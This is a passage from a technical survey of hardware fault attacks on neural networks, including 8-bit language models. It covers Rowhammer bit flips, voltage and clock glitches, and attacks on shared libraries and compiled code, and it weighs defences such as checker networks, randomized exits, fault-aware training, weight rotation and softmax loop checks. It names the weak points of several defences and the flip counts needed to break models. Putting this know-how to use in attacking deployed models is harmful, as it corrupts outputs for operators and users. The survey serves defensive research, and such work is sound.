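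| Flipped bit | First layer | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | 70.19 | 70.19 | 70.19 | 70.19 | 70.19 |
| Sign bit | 28.09 | 6.43 | 2.08 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The numbers are accuracy losses in percentage points. The top exponent bit needs protection in every layer, the sign bit needs it mainly in the first layers, and the fraction bits need almost none. Yan and colleagues propose triplicating the sensitive bits or protecting them with an error-correcting code. The code reduced the worst loss from a sign flip from over 28 points to 0.27 and added an average of only 0.24 bits per parameter.

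Finding the worst single bit flip is much more useful to a designer than averaging over random flips, but it covers only the case where one bit in the whole network is wrong. If an attacker flips the same bit in two of three copies, the wrong value wins the vote. Since the flips persist, the attacker can make them hours apart, unless the program writes the corrected value back whenever the copies disagree.

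### A small network as the checker

Instead of running a large network twice, a program can compare it with a much smaller one. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *DeepDyve*, propose the following procedure for classifiers:

1. The main network and a small checker network both process the input.
2. If their labels match, the program accepts the answer.
3. If the labels differ, the program runs the main network again and accepts the new answer, whether or not it matches the checker's.

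The last step ensures that disagreements between the two networks do not reduce accuracy, since a healthy main network gives the same answer again. They only cost time. If both costs are expressed as shares of the main network's computation, the total is

added computation = cost of the checker + share of inputs on which the networks disagree

A larger checker needs more computation but disagrees with the main network less often. Li and colleagues shrink the main network by multiplying the number of channels in every layer by a factor α, which reduces the computation to about α² of the original. They found that agreement follows the curve b − a/α, with constants a and b fitted to a few trained checkers. The sum of the checker's relative computation and the disagreement rate is then α² + 1 − b + a/α, which is smallest when α = ∛(a/2). For CIFAR-10, a is 0.003, so the best checker has about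 11% of the main network's channels.

They train the checker by knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one. This makes it copy some of the large network's mistakes, which avoids unnecessary reruns. In simulations with 8-bit networks and random bit flips, the results varied widely:

| Images | Agreement without faults | Added computation | Harmful faults detected |
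|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 91.62% | 9.18% | 75.90% |
| German traffic signs, 43 classes | 98.75% | 2.68% | 98.15% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 75.82% | 27.48% | 74.33% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 79.19% | 36.91% | 78.03% |

Li and colleagues summarize their results as a 90% reduction in risk for around 10% more computation. When every mistake counts equally, only the results on traffic signs reach this level. Giving little weight to the classes that the main network recognizes poorly raises coverage to 86.94% on CIFAR-10 but lowers it on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Coverage on CIFAR-100 reaches 90.66%, with 9.88% more computation, only when the program limits its checks to the most reliable quarter of the classes.

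The checker can also treat similar classes, such as cats and dogs, as one. This avoids some reruns, but the comparison misses every fault that changes the predicted label from cat to dog. Random faults are especially likely to cause such mistakes, because they tend to push an image into a class that is already close to the original one in the network's representation.

This is a good design for a transient fault that occurs once. Even if random faults affected both networks, their outputs would match only 8.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and less than 3% of the time on the other image sets. Li and colleagues also show that the checker works where range checks fail. In their 8-bit classifier example, the largest activations stayed within the normal range in every failure.

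The rerun is the weak point, because no check follows it. On an input where the networks already disagree, the attacker needs only one successful strike during the rerun. In the earlier illustration, this attack would succeed 34.3% of the time. On other inputs, the attacker must first cause a mismatch, but any wrong label is enough, which is easier than producing the same wrong label twice. Li and colleagues consider it too difficult to recognize inputs on which the networks disagree while the device is running. But they also assume that the attacker knows the network in full, and an attacker with copies of both networks could look for such inputs in advance.

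The design also relies on a fault not recurring in the rerun. Li and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that Rowhammer takes minutes to prepare. This does not address the main danger, which is that a bit Rowhammer has flipped in a stored weight stays flipped, so the rerun reads it again.

Abumandour and colleagues tested this case in 2026 with their bit-flip attack CoarseHammer. They used a checker half the size of the main network and flipped 20 bits in each. The attack reduced agreement between the two networks from 84% of inputs to 1%. The defence flagged more than 96% of inputs, but the reruns did not restore the correct answers.

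The program could have recovered from this attack by reloading both networks from a protected copy after ten disagreements in a row, at least until the attacker flipped new bits. If the networks normally disagree on 16% of inputs, such a run would occur by chance only about once in 90 million sequences of ten unrelated inputs. CoarseHammer is designed only to ruin accuracy, so the test does not show how often an attacker who also tried to keep the networks in agreement could make both give the same wrong label.

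### Random timing

Identical timing helps an attacker hit both runs, so the program can wait a random time before each one. Suppose the delay moves the targeted operation to one of ten equally likely moments, and the attacker has to guess which. In the illustration, each strike then succeeds with probability 3.4% instead of 34.3%, and both succeed 0.12% of the time instead of 11.8%. Random timing thus reduces the attacker's chance of success about tenfold against a single run and about a hundredfold against two. A mistimed strike may also corrupt something else, which the comparison may detect.

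The random delay helps only if the attacker cannot detect when an operation begins. A device's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions can reveal this, allowing the attacker to time the fault. Repetition makes the leakage worse because each run processes the same intermediate values, giving the attacker another chance to observe them. Erata and colleagues cite earlier work in which duplicated instructions leaked more information through such signals. Random timing also has no effect on bits the attacker has already flipped in memory.

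### Randomized self-reduction

Another way to make the runs differ is to change the numbers they process. Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Richard Lipton and others studied programs that give wrong results for some inputs, and showed how to get correct results from them by running them on random inputs. For a linear function f, the rule is

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

where r is a fresh random vector. Take the matrix B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] from the earlier examples and the input x = (1, 2), whose correct output is (19, 22). With r = (3, 1), the program computes (4, 3) × B = (41, 48) and (3, 1) × B = (22, 26). The difference is (19, 22).

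If the program gives wrong results for a share ε of random inputs, this calculation is correct for every input with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε, because both of its products have to be right. If the faults are independent and 2ε is less than one half, repeating the calculation with new random vectors and taking the majority result makes an error very unlikely. With ε = 0.01, nine repetitions bring the chance of a wrong majority below one in a million. With ε = 0.343, a single repetition is guaranteed to be correct with a probability of only 31.4%, so the bound gives no protection however often it is repeated.

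Whether randomization exposes a fault that recurs in every repetition depends on the fault:

- A fault may replace the first entry of f(x + r) with zero. With r = (3, 1), the program gets 0 − 22 = −22. With r = (1, 1), f(r) is (12, 14), so it gets −12. The repetitions disagree, whereas plain repetition would have given zero both times.
- A fault may always add 8 to that entry. The result is then 27 for every r, and the repetitions agree on the wrong answer.
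- A flipped bit may change the stored weight 5 to 13. With r = (3, 1), the program now gets 73 − 46 = 27. The damaged layer is still linear, so the random vector cancels out exactly as before, and every repetition gives 27.

To detect a damaged weight, the program can take f(r) from a table that the developer computed with intact weights. The random vector then no longer cancels if a weight is damaged. In the example, the program gets 73 − 22 = 51 with r = (3, 1) and 47 − 12 = 35 with r = (1, 1), and the mismatch reveals the damage. The table also saves computing one of the two products in each repetition, but it takes memory, and the program should not use the same few vectors for long.

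Fully connected and convolutional layers allow this method, and so do average pooling and normalization with fixed parameters. The bias cancels in the subtraction, so the program has to add it afterwards, and that step needs separate protection. ReLU, softmax and max pooling are not linear. Attention multiplies two matrices that both depend on the input. To hide both, the program splits each into two random parts and needs four products:

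AB = A₁B₁ + A₂B₁ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₂

Three repetitions with a majority vote therefore take six times the original computation for an ordinary layer, and twelve times if the program splits both matrices. For x + r to look completely random, r must cover the whole range of the arithmetic, such as all 32-bit integers. An int8 network would then have to multiply 32-bit numbers and would also lose most of its speed advantage. In floating point, a large r would exceed x by so much that rounding would destroy the result.

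Erata and colleagues tested the method on cryptographic operations, not neural networks, using an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller. They repeated each protected operation ten times and attempted 1,280 voltage glitches per operation. On average, faulty outputs fell by 95.4%. The operation most similar to a network layer is the number theoretic transform, a linear function related to the Fourier transform. Its faulty outputs fell from 63 to 5.

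The few remaining faults probably hit something that the ten repetitions share, such as the code that prepares the inputs or counts the votes, because one short glitch should not be able to corrupt most of the repetitions. Erata and colleagues observed glitches that damaged the memory allocation without crashing the device. They also point out that the method does not protect its own random number generator. If a fault makes r zero every time, the program only performs plain repetition.

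For a large matrix product, Freivalds' check is usually the better choice because it requires far less computation. Self-reduction makes more sense for a small layer in integer arithmetic when the operator also wants to hide the values from someone who measures the power consumption.

### Random exits from the network

*Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) randomizes which part of the network gives the answer. It is designed to defend against bit flips in stored weights, which plain repetition does not protect against. It builds on early-exit networks, which were originally designed to save time by attaching small classifiers to the hidden layers so that easy inputs can skip the remaining layers.

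An ordinary early-exit network stops at the first exit classifier whose confidence exceeds a threshold, which makes its behaviour predictable. In one network that Wang and colleagues examined, more than 75% of the images left through three exits, so an attacker could concentrate on those. Aegis instead draws three to five exits at random for each input and uses the first of them whose confidence exceeds a threshold between 0.80 and 0.95, or the last one if none does. This spreads the inputs almost evenly over all exits.

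Wang and colleagues also train the added classifiers on the outputs of a network with simulated bit flips, and leave the original network unchanged. They tested three published attacks that search for the best bits to flip. TBT plants a backdoor in the last layer, so that any image with a certain pattern gets the attacker's label. ProFlip does the same but can use any layer. TA-LBF makes the network mislabel one particular image. The adaptive versions take all the exits into account when they choose the bits. Each attack could flip up to 50 bits, and the table gives the range of success rates over eight combinations of network and image set:

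| Attack | No defence | Aegis, original attack | Aegis, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 64.1 to 100% | 10.1 to 36.0% | 27.0 to 58.1% |
| TA-LBF | 51.8 to 100% | 0.3 to 20.1% | 10.2 to 60.8% |
| ProFlip | 77.4 to 99.1% | 15.6 to 33.9% | 25.8 to 43.6% |

Choosing exits at random reduces the attack's success rate. Adaptive TA-LBF succeeded 78.2 to 100% of the time against an early-exit network without random selection. But success rates of up to 60% are still high for a defence that raises no alarm. The flips persist, so the attacker can resubmit the same image until a different exit is chosen. If each attempt succeeds 40% of the time and the attempts are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one of four attempts will succeed.

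Wang and colleagues also tried a version of ProFlip that flips bits only in the first three hidden layers, on which nearly all the exits depend. It succeeded more often than the ordinary adaptive version in six of the eight cases, with a maximum success rate of 51.7%, though they consider it ineffective. It also lowered accuracy on normal images by 6.2 to 27.8 percentage points, which an operator could notice.

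Because many inputs exit early, Aegis cut average inference time to 46.1–59.4% of the original on two small computers. Accuracy fell by 0.28 to 1.96 points. The added classifiers enlarged a VGG16 model from 58.3 to 65.6 MB, but more than tripled the size of a small ResNet, from 1.9 to 6.1 MB. An operator could use some of the time saved to get a second answer from a different set of exits and compare the two, though Wang and colleagues did not test this. The comparison would raise alarms for some failed attacks, but exits also sometimes disagree when there is no fault, so the operator would first have to measure the false alarm rate.

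## Training and transforming models to tolerate faults

Fault-aware training changes the network itself instead of adding a check around it. Engineers simulate faults during training so that the finished network still gives good answers when some of its bits are wrong. This usually adds no overhead at inference. Like clipping, it masks faults without reporting them. Related methods change how a finished network represents its weights, so that each wrong bit does less harm.

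### The training loop and its objective

In ordinary training, a program runs a small batch of labeled examples through the network and measures how wrong the answers are (the loss). It then computes the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss, moves the weights a little in that direction and continues with the next batch. Fault-aware training adds a second run with faults. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, developed a version for memory that runs below its rated voltage, which saves energy but makes some memory cells fail. They extended it to deliberate faults in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021). The program repeats these steps:

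1. It limits every weight to the interval from −w_max to w_max and quantizes it.
2. It runs a batch with the quantized weights and computes the gradient.
3. It flips each stored bit with probability p, runs the same batch with the damaged weights and computes a second gradient.
4. It updates the original, undamaged weights with both gradients.

The flips from one round therefore don't carry over to the next. Flips at the start of training can keep the network from learning at all, so the program introduces them only once the loss falls below a set level.

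This procedure looks for weights w that minimize an expected loss:

E[ L(f(x; w̃), y) + L(f(x; w), y) ]

Here f(x; w) is the network's answer to the example x, y is the correct label, L is the loss, and w̃ is a copy of the weights with random flips. The expectation E averages over examples and flips. A claim about security needs a different objective:

E[ max L(f(x; w̃), y) ]

The maximum covers every w̃ that an attacker can reach with at most ε flips.

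Minimising the average loss under faults and minimising the worst-case loss can favour different networks. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 possible faults each raise the loss by 0.01 and the last one raises it by 5. Halving the small increases lowers the average by about 0.005, and so does eliminating the large one, but only eliminating the large one limits the damage from an attacker who can choose the fault.

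### Random flips and clipped weights

Stutz and colleagues ran their main tests on a classifier with 5.5 million weights and the small images of CIFAR-10. They found that details of quantization that hardly affect normal accuracy have a large effect on fault tolerance. With a common 8-bit scheme, flipping 0.5% of the weight bits raised the error, the share of mislabeled images, from 4.36% to 24.76%. The error rose only to 11.28% when they fitted the range of the integers to each layer, used unsigned integers and rounded each weight to the nearest step instead of always down. Rounding matters even more with 4-bit weights. Flipping one bit in 2,000 raised the error to 90.40%, no better than guessing, in a network that always rounded down, but the same network had an error of 5.75% when weights were rounded to the nearest step.

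The improved quantization is the starting point for the other results, all with 8-bit weights:

| Training | Error without flips | 1% of bits flipped | 1.5% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved quantization only | 4.32% | 32.05% | 68.65% |
| Weights clipped to ±0.1 | 4.82% | 8.93% | 12.22% |
| Clipped weights and random flips | 4.90% | 7.41% | 8.65% |
| Clipping adjusted to each layer, and random flips | 4.62% | 6.36% | 7.02% |

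Flipping one percent of the bits changes about 440,000 of them. Memory with a standard error-correcting code could not correct all of these errors, because the code can correct only one per 64-bit word and 13.5% of the words would contain two or more.

Most of the improvement comes from weight clipping, which limits the size of the weights during training and is unrelated to the clipping of activations at inference. Stutz and colleagues argue that clipping helps because it makes the network rely on many weights together, so each one matters less. The training loss is lower for confident answers, which require large differences between the class scores, and without large weights the network can produce these differences only by combining many small ones. Clipping doesn't make the errors smaller relative to the weights, because the integers always cover the full range of the weights and a flip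 of the top bit is therefore as large relative to the other weights as before.

They tested this explanation by training a clipped network to aim for 90% confidence instead of 100%, which reduces the pressure to use many weights. With 1% of the bits flipped, its error was 29.40%, compared with 13.08% for the same network trained with the usual target.

### Faults that differ from those in training

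A network can adapt too closely to the faults it is trained on. Stutz and colleagues trained a network with one fixed pattern of faults that flipped 2.5% of the bits, as an engineer might after measuring a particular chip. The network mislabeled 7.4% of the images under that pattern but 61.6% under random patterns with the same number of flips.

Networks trained on fresh random bit flips did much better on unfamiliar patterns, including errors measured on two real memory chips. The errors were scattered on the first chip, while on the second they lined up in columns and were mostly flips from 0 to 1. A network trained with 2% random flips had an error of 7.58% on the first chip, where 2.75% of the bits were wrong, and 7.34% on the second, where 1.08% were wrong. These results are good evidence that the training helps against accidental faults, but weaker evidence that it helps against an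 attacker, whose flips are rare and concentrated on the bits that matter most.

Tolerance to flipped weights also carries over poorly to activations. The best network in the table had an error of 6.36% with 1% of its weight bits flipped, but 19.83% with only 0.5% of its activation bits flipped. Very tight weight clipping made activation faults more harmful. Training with activation flips reduced the error at the 0.5% rate to 10.16%. But when Stutz and colleagues trained a network on flips in weights, inputs and activations together, its error without any faults rose from 4.62% to 9.16%. Fault-aware training therefore protects less well against transient faults, such as a pulse during the computation, than against flipped weights.

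Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, simulated several random bit flips per inference in quantized networks. They flipped bits in each layer's 8-bit inputs, weights and outputs, and in its 32-bit biases and accumulators. The 32-bit values were the most sensitive, because a flip in one of their mostly unused high bits produces a huge number.

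These huge numbers also disrupted training, because the program adjusts its scale factors to the values it observes, and a single flip in a 32-bit value could distort them. Vinck and colleagues therefore injected no faults into the 32-bit values during training and assumed that the hardware protects them. Under that assumption and allowing a 1% loss in accuracy, a small digit classifier tolerated over 50% more faults than an ordinary one, and a larger image classifier tolerated three times as many. Neither lost accuracy when there were no faults. But they were trained and tested with the same number of faults, so an operator who cannot predict that number may gain less.

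### Flips chosen by an attacker

Training against the worst case requires searching for harmful bit flips in every round, so the attack must be fast. Stutz and colleagues built one that follows the gradient to find up to ε damaging flips, at most one per weight. During training it runs for ten steps per batch. For the final test, they ran it for 100 steps from each of 80 starting points and kept the worst result. The attacker in this test knows the whole defence, because the defence consists entirely of the network's weights and the attacker knows both the weights and how they are stored.

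| Training (CIFAR-10) | No flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 480 flips | 640 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved quantization only | 4.89% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% | 91.18% |
| Clipped weights | 5.34% | 20.48% | 60.76% | 79.12% | 83.93% |
| Clipped weights, random flips | 5.42% | 14.66% | 33.86% | 54.24% | 80.36% |
| Clipped weights, chosen flips | 5.54% | 15.20% | 26.22% | 55.06% | 77.43% |

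All three defences raise the number of flips an attacker needs, but none prevents the attack. The network in the third row was trained with about 880,000 random flips at a time, yet 640 chosen flips reduced its accuracy almost to chance. Training on chosen flips had a clear advantage over training on random ones at just one attack size, 320 flips. Stutz and colleagues found that training on chosen flips becomes too difficult with larger ε and depends heavily on the attack's settings.

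Results were more mixed on other images. On handwritten digits, a network trained with random flips had an error of 69.90% after 160 flips, compared with 19.44% for one trained with flips chosen to force a particular label. On Tiny ImageNet, even the network trained with chosen flips had an error of 97.73% after 240 flips.

As with DeepNcode, requiring an attacker to make more exact bit flips helps more against Rowhammer than against an electromagnetic pulse. A pulse's flips are not chosen for their effect, so the results for random errors are a better guide to how the network will tolerate them, as long as the damaged share of the model stays within the range used in training.

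The figures also depend on how good the attack is, because failing to find harmful flips does not prove that none exist. When Stutz and colleagues let their attack raise the loss in any way, the network without clipped weights had an error of only 8.54% after 320 flips. The error was 91.18% when they made the attack push every image towards one label instead. The older progressive bit-flip attack needed 2,253 flips on average to bring the error of the network trained on random flips above 90%, whereas the new attack reached 80% with 640. A better attack could need even fewer flips.

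### The design of the network

The choice of layers can matter as much as the training. Most image classifiers use batch normalization, which rescales activations with averages collected during training. Stutz and colleagues used group normalization, which computes the averages anew for each input. In a clipped network, 160 flips found by the older attack raised the error to 14.84% with group normalization and to 89.48% with batch normalization, although the attack did not change the normalization parameters. One plausible reason is that averages computed from the damaged activations partly compensate for the damage, while stored averages no longer match the activations.

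The first and last layers are the most vulnerable. In the network with clipped weights, 320 bit flips in the first convolutional layer alone caused the 60.76% error in the table. Training on chosen bit flips reduced this error to 12.33%, which left the last layer most vulnerable, with an error of 26.22%. An operator could combine such training with exact checks on the first and last layers.

Making a float32 network larger does not make it more tolerant of bit flips. Hong and colleagues compared a 21,840-parameter digit classifier with a wider version that had 85,670 parameters. About half of the parameters in each were vulnerable to a single flip, so the wider network had about four times as many of them. Dropout trains a network to work with missing neurons, which are a much smaller disturbance than a weight of 10^38, and it reduced the vulnerable share only from 50.2% to 49.4%.

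Some designs combine a new arrangement of layers with bounded activations and fault-aware training. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, rebuilt two of them, RedNet and DieHardNet, and tested them with random bit flips in 8-bit weights. Over a wide range of damage, the two designs reduced the additional error from these flips by only about 10% on average.

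### A network that repairs its weights

Ma and Bloom's method trains the network so that the program can recognize and repair a wrong weight without a stored copy of it. They designed it for small networks on ordinary chips in satellites and other places with strong radiation. The networks predict a number, such as the remaining life of an engine, instead of a class.

During training, an extra penalty pushes each row of weights towards a combination of 32 fixed wave patterns, so that the values in a row depend on one another. At inference, the program repairs a row as follows:

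1. It computes the closest combination of the wave patterns.
2. It scores each weight by the square of its distance from that combination, divided by the square of the largest value in the row.
3. If one score is high and stands out from the others, it removes that weight and computes the combination again from the rest.
4. It replaces the weight with the value from the second combination.

For example, with a row of four weights and a single flat pattern, the closest combination is just the average. If a flip in the top bit changes the row from (4, 4, 4, 4) to (4, 4, −124, 4), the average becomes −28. The wrong weight scores 0.60 and the others 0.07. The program sets the wrong weight to zero and gets a new average of 3, which is much closer to the original 4 than −124 is. The program repairs the totals inside each hidden layer in the same way, which catches some faults in weights and biases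 that it missed earlier.

Across six datasets, the median network tolerated 2.04 times as many flipped bits as an unprotected one before its prediction error rose by 5%. With a standard error-correcting code, the figure was 1.62 times. For a 50% rise in error, the figures were 1.96 and 1.07 times, respectively. The same trained networks had 23.4% less additional error with the repair switched on than with it off.

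Even if the program repairs the stored weights only once every 256 inferences, a typical layer takes 2 to 2.5 times the original arithmetic, not much less than running it three times. The fault-free prediction error rose by 0.3% in the median dataset but by 11.8% in the worst. The networks take up only 18 to 70 KB, so where a protected copy is available, checking the weights against a hash and reloading them if they have changed would be simpler and would restore them exactly.

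This method suits heavy random damage better than a few chosen flips. With up to 1% of the bits flipped, the error-correcting code did better than this method. The program is also poor at detecting flips of the second-highest bit. These flips made it only 4 percentage points more likely to flag the row, compared with about 77 for flips of the top bit, and they caused almost a third of the damage from single flips. Ma and Bloom tested the method with random bursts, but an attacker who knew the rule would choose the second-highest bit.

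### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization was one of the first transformations that researchers proposed as a defence, because an 8-bit integer cannot jump to 10^38. Hong and colleagues tested every possible single flip in LeNet5, a digit classifier with about 62,000 parameters:

| Version of LeNet5 | Accuracy | Vulnerable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 99.24% | 49.0% |
| 8-bit integers | 99.03% | 0% |
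| Binarized | 98.39% | 1.0% |

Binarization reduces each weight to −1 or 1, so a bit flip can only reverse its sign. Binarization did slightly worse than 8-bit integers here because the method leaves the first convolutional layer in its original format. That layer and the last one contained 570 of the 623 vulnerable parameters.

Quantization stops single-flip attacks on this small network. It doesn't stop attacks that use several flips, since 160 chosen flips made an 8-bit classifier collapse. The small-network test also stored every parameter in 8 bits, whereas most deployed networks keep their biases at 32 bits, which leaves them open to CoarseHammer.

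Binarization does not make repeated bit flips as impractical as it first seemed to. Stutz and colleagues recount that the researchers who proposed it as a defence needed 541 flips to break a binarized ResNet-20 with the progressive bit-flip attack. Soon afterwards, a version of the attack that aims for a particular label needed only 35. The binarized network had not changed, so the first figure reflected the limits of the attack more than the strength of the defence.

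### Rotating the weights of a language model

Hong and colleagues' result for 8-bit integers does not carry over to language models. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) found that flipping the top bit of a single weight in Qwen2.5-7B raises perplexity from 6.13 to about 428,000. The 8-bit integer format limits how much the flip can change the weight, but that weight multiplies an activation that reaches 141, the largest of the layer's 3,584 inputs. The resulting error in the output is the weight's error times the activation, so an extreme activation turns a limited error into a large one. Two other models had similar weights, each of which also multiplied one of the two largest activations in its layer.

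Rotated Robustness spreads these extreme activations over many positions. It relies on the identity

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

where X holds the activations, W the weights, and Q is a rotation, a matrix for which QQᵀ is the identity matrix. The developer computes QᵀW once and stores it in place of W. During inference, the program rotates the activations before each multiplication. In two dimensions, the rotation turns (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). Suppose the activations are 8 and 0. A fault that adds 1 to the first weight makes the output wrong by 8. After the rotation, both activations are 5.66, and the same fault in either weight makes the output wrong by only 5.66.

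Repeating this step d times spreads one activation over 2^d positions and divides its size by 2^(d/2). Spread over 2,048 positions, an activation of 141 contributes about 3.1 to each. To save time, the method applies more of these steps to the largest activations than to the others. Contributions from several activations can still add up at the same position, so some rotated activations may be large.

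The rotation needs no retraining. Liu and Chen list weight reconstruction (WRecon) among the hardening methods that do need further training or fine-tuning, which takes a lot of compute for large models and may affect their normal quality. On an Nvidia H200 GPU, the rotation added 5.2 to 14.1% to the time for reading a prompt and 0.5 to 9.8% to the time for generating each token. It increased storage by less than 0.6%.

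In the first test with deliberate faults, the attacker could see the rotated weights and their gradients but not the settings of the defence. Liu and Chen ran the progressive bit-flip attack separately on the unprotected and rotated versions of eight models, with up to 100 flips, and counted a model as broken when its perplexity exceeded 100. The unprotected models broke after 2 to 18 flips. With the rotation, one model broke after 79 flips, another after 99, and the other six survived all 100.

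Existing software may provide much of this benefit. Liu and Chen also tested QuaRot, a general rotation that engineers already use to make quantization more accurate. It protected the three smallest models less well, but the same five larger models still withstood 100 flips.

In the second test, the attacker knows everything about the defence. Liu and Chen took three known single-flip failures and calculated how many stored bits the attacker would have to change to cause the same error in each defended model:

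| Defence | OPT-125M | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RADAR (signatures for groups of weights) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| FaR (rewired connections) | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| QuaRot | 2,714 | 12,341 | 12,264 |
| Rotated Robustness | 1,906 | 6,133 | 12,197 |

The two flips for RADAR confirm that an attacker who knows its groups and key can cancel a change in the signature with a second flip. For the rotations, the large numbers count the flips needed to repeat an old attack, and a new attack can need far fewer. In the first test, OPT-125M broke after 79 flips even though the attacker knew less about the defence, but the damage was less severe than in the repeated failure. Liu and Chen warn that their figures are not a lower bound for all attacks. Rotation is a good way to remove known single points of failure, but the evidence so far suggests that an attacker needs tens of flips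 to break the smallest models and more than 100 to break the larger ones, not thousands.

### High-precision values and continued fine-tuning

These favourable results leave out the values that CoarseHammer targets. Stutz and colleagues stored biases and normalization parameters in as few bits as the weights, and Ma and Bloom used 8-bit biases and assumed the scale factors were safe. Liu and Chen allowed flips only in the integer weights, though they point out that a recent attack, Flip-S, changes a whole group of weights at once by corrupting their scale factor. Rotation cannot protect normalization parameters, because moving them to rotated positions would change what the layer computes.

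Storing biases in 8 bits could itself be a useful defence, because a bit flip could then change a bias by no more than the range of that layer's biases. Developers would need inference code that supports 8-bit biases, and their effect on CoarseHammer is untested.

Abumandour and colleagues tested whether an operator could defend against CoarseHammer by continuing to fine-tune the network. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so an attack that depends on their exact values may stop working. It did not stop CoarseHammer, which requires knowledge only of the network's architecture. Two larger networks partly recovered, presumably because further training adjusted other weights to compensate for the damage. However, an attacker can undo such a recovery with another bit flip, and restoring the biases from a protected copy would be faster and more complete.

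## Faults in the inference code and in the defence itself

The defences described so far protect weights, activations, sums and answers. The program that processes them also consists of bits, and a fault there can ruin every answer even if all the stored weights are correct. The fault can be in the model's own code, in a library the model calls, or in the few instructions a defence uses to compare two values and raise an alarm.

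### The model's own code

A framework such as PyTorch runs a network by reading a description of it and calling ready-made routines. A deep-learning compiler turns the network into a program of its own, in which the layers become loops, address calculations and branches. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examines how bit flips affect 16 such programs, nearly all image classifiers, built with two common compilers. The researchers flipped the bits of the code one at a time. About 2% of the flips, or 16,599 per program on average, reduced a classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing without crashing the program.

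They then attacked nine compiled classifiers through Rowhammer and needed 1.4 flips on average. They cite 12.25 to 23.63 flips for three earlier attacks on weights, but those figures come from the original papers, whose networks and goals differ. The gap also matters mainly for quantized networks, because Hong and colleagues had already broken float32 networks with a single weight flip. Quantization hardly helps against faults in code. The 8-bit classifiers still had 11,588 to 15,846 vulnerable code bits each and failed after 1.4 to 1.6 flips.

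The attacker doesn't need to know the weights either, because about half of the vulnerable bits in one program were also vulnerable in programs with the same architecture but different weights.

Defences that inspect weights miss these attacks because the weights don't change, so every hash and signature still matches. Even DeepAttest, which uses trusted hardware to verify a fingerprint in the weights, would find the fingerprint intact. Chen, Liu and colleagues argue that most of the defences they list would miss the attacks, but they didn't run those defences. Repeating the inference doesn't help, because the second run executes the same damaged code. A test input with a known answer should work better, because it tests the code as well as the weights.

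### A library that many models share

*Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents FrameFlip, an attack on OpenBLAS, a library of matrix routines that PyTorch, TensorFlow and other frameworks can use. The operating system keeps one copy of a shared library in memory, so a flipped bit in that copy affects every program that uses the library until the machine restarts.

The researchers reversed 116 branches in the matrix multiplication routine, one at a time, and measured the effect on ten combinations of network and image set. Reversing many of these branches did severe damage in nearly all ten combinations. Reversing one branch reduced the accuracy of three ImageNet classifiers from 71–77% to zero. This is worse than guessing, probably because the damaged routine makes the same mistake every time. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, and retraining the model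 does not prevent the attack.

FrameFlip depends on programs sharing a copy of the library. Developers can avoid sharing it by building the library into each program, which makes the files larger. But the routine then becomes part of the program's own code, and attacks on compiled models show that this code is vulnerable too.

Li, Wang and colleagues also tested DeepDyve, the defence that compares a network with a small checker. It detected 95.52% of the faults, but they count it as a failure because its false positive rate was 99.42%. An operator might disagree, since alarms on nearly every input are hard to miss. The real problem is that DeepDyve responds by rerunning the network with the same damaged library.

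A checksum on the matrix product could detect such a fault, but only if separate code computes the prediction. With the earlier matrices A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], a fault that ends the inner loop after the first term of each sum gives [[5, 6], [15, 18]] instead of [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. If the program computes the predicted row sums in the same loop, as an extra column of B, it gets 1×11 = 11 and 3×11 = 33. These match the row sums of the wrong result, so the check passes. A separate routine would predict 41 and 93, and the check would fail. This follows from the algebra but still needs testing on real code faults.

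### Ending the softmax loop early

Transient faults can disturb code too. The preprint *A Countermeasure to Glitch-based Fault Injection Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes clock and voltage glitch attacks on digit classifiers running on an ARM Cortex-M4 microcontroller. The attacks targeted softmax, which the program computes in two loops. The first calculates and sums an exponential for each class, and the second divides each exponential by the total.

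If a glitch ends the first loop after class 0, the total contains only that class's exponential, and the exponentials for the other classes are still zero. The network then outputs class 0 with a probability of 1. Accuracy fell from 97.74% to 9.77% with clock glitches and to 12.51% with voltage glitches, although the voltage glitches also often hung the device. The accuracy of three larger networks fell to between 9.33% and 10.64%.

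None of the usual checks would notice. The weights are correct, the matrix products are finished, and the output consists of ordinary probabilities that add up to 1. The proposed countermeasure therefore changes the code in two ways:

1. After each loop, the program checks that the loop counter has reached the number of classes.
2. The second loop calculates the exponentials again before dividing, and the program checks that the results add up to 1.

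With three classes whose exponentials are 1, 2 and 5, the second change works like this:

| | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |
| First loop ends early, original code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First loop ends early, new code | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The new code detected every glitch in the tests and left normal accuracy unchanged. The preprint gives no running time, but ten extra exponentials add little to the roughly 111,000 multiplications in the smallest network. The code as published stops the device if the sum differs from 1 at all, so a commercial product would need a small tolerance for rounding.

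A device that needs only the label can also skip softmax, because the class with the highest score always has the highest probability. The loop that finds the highest score would then need the same protection.

Each of the new checks is a single branch, and the preprint reports no test in which a second glitch hits that branch.

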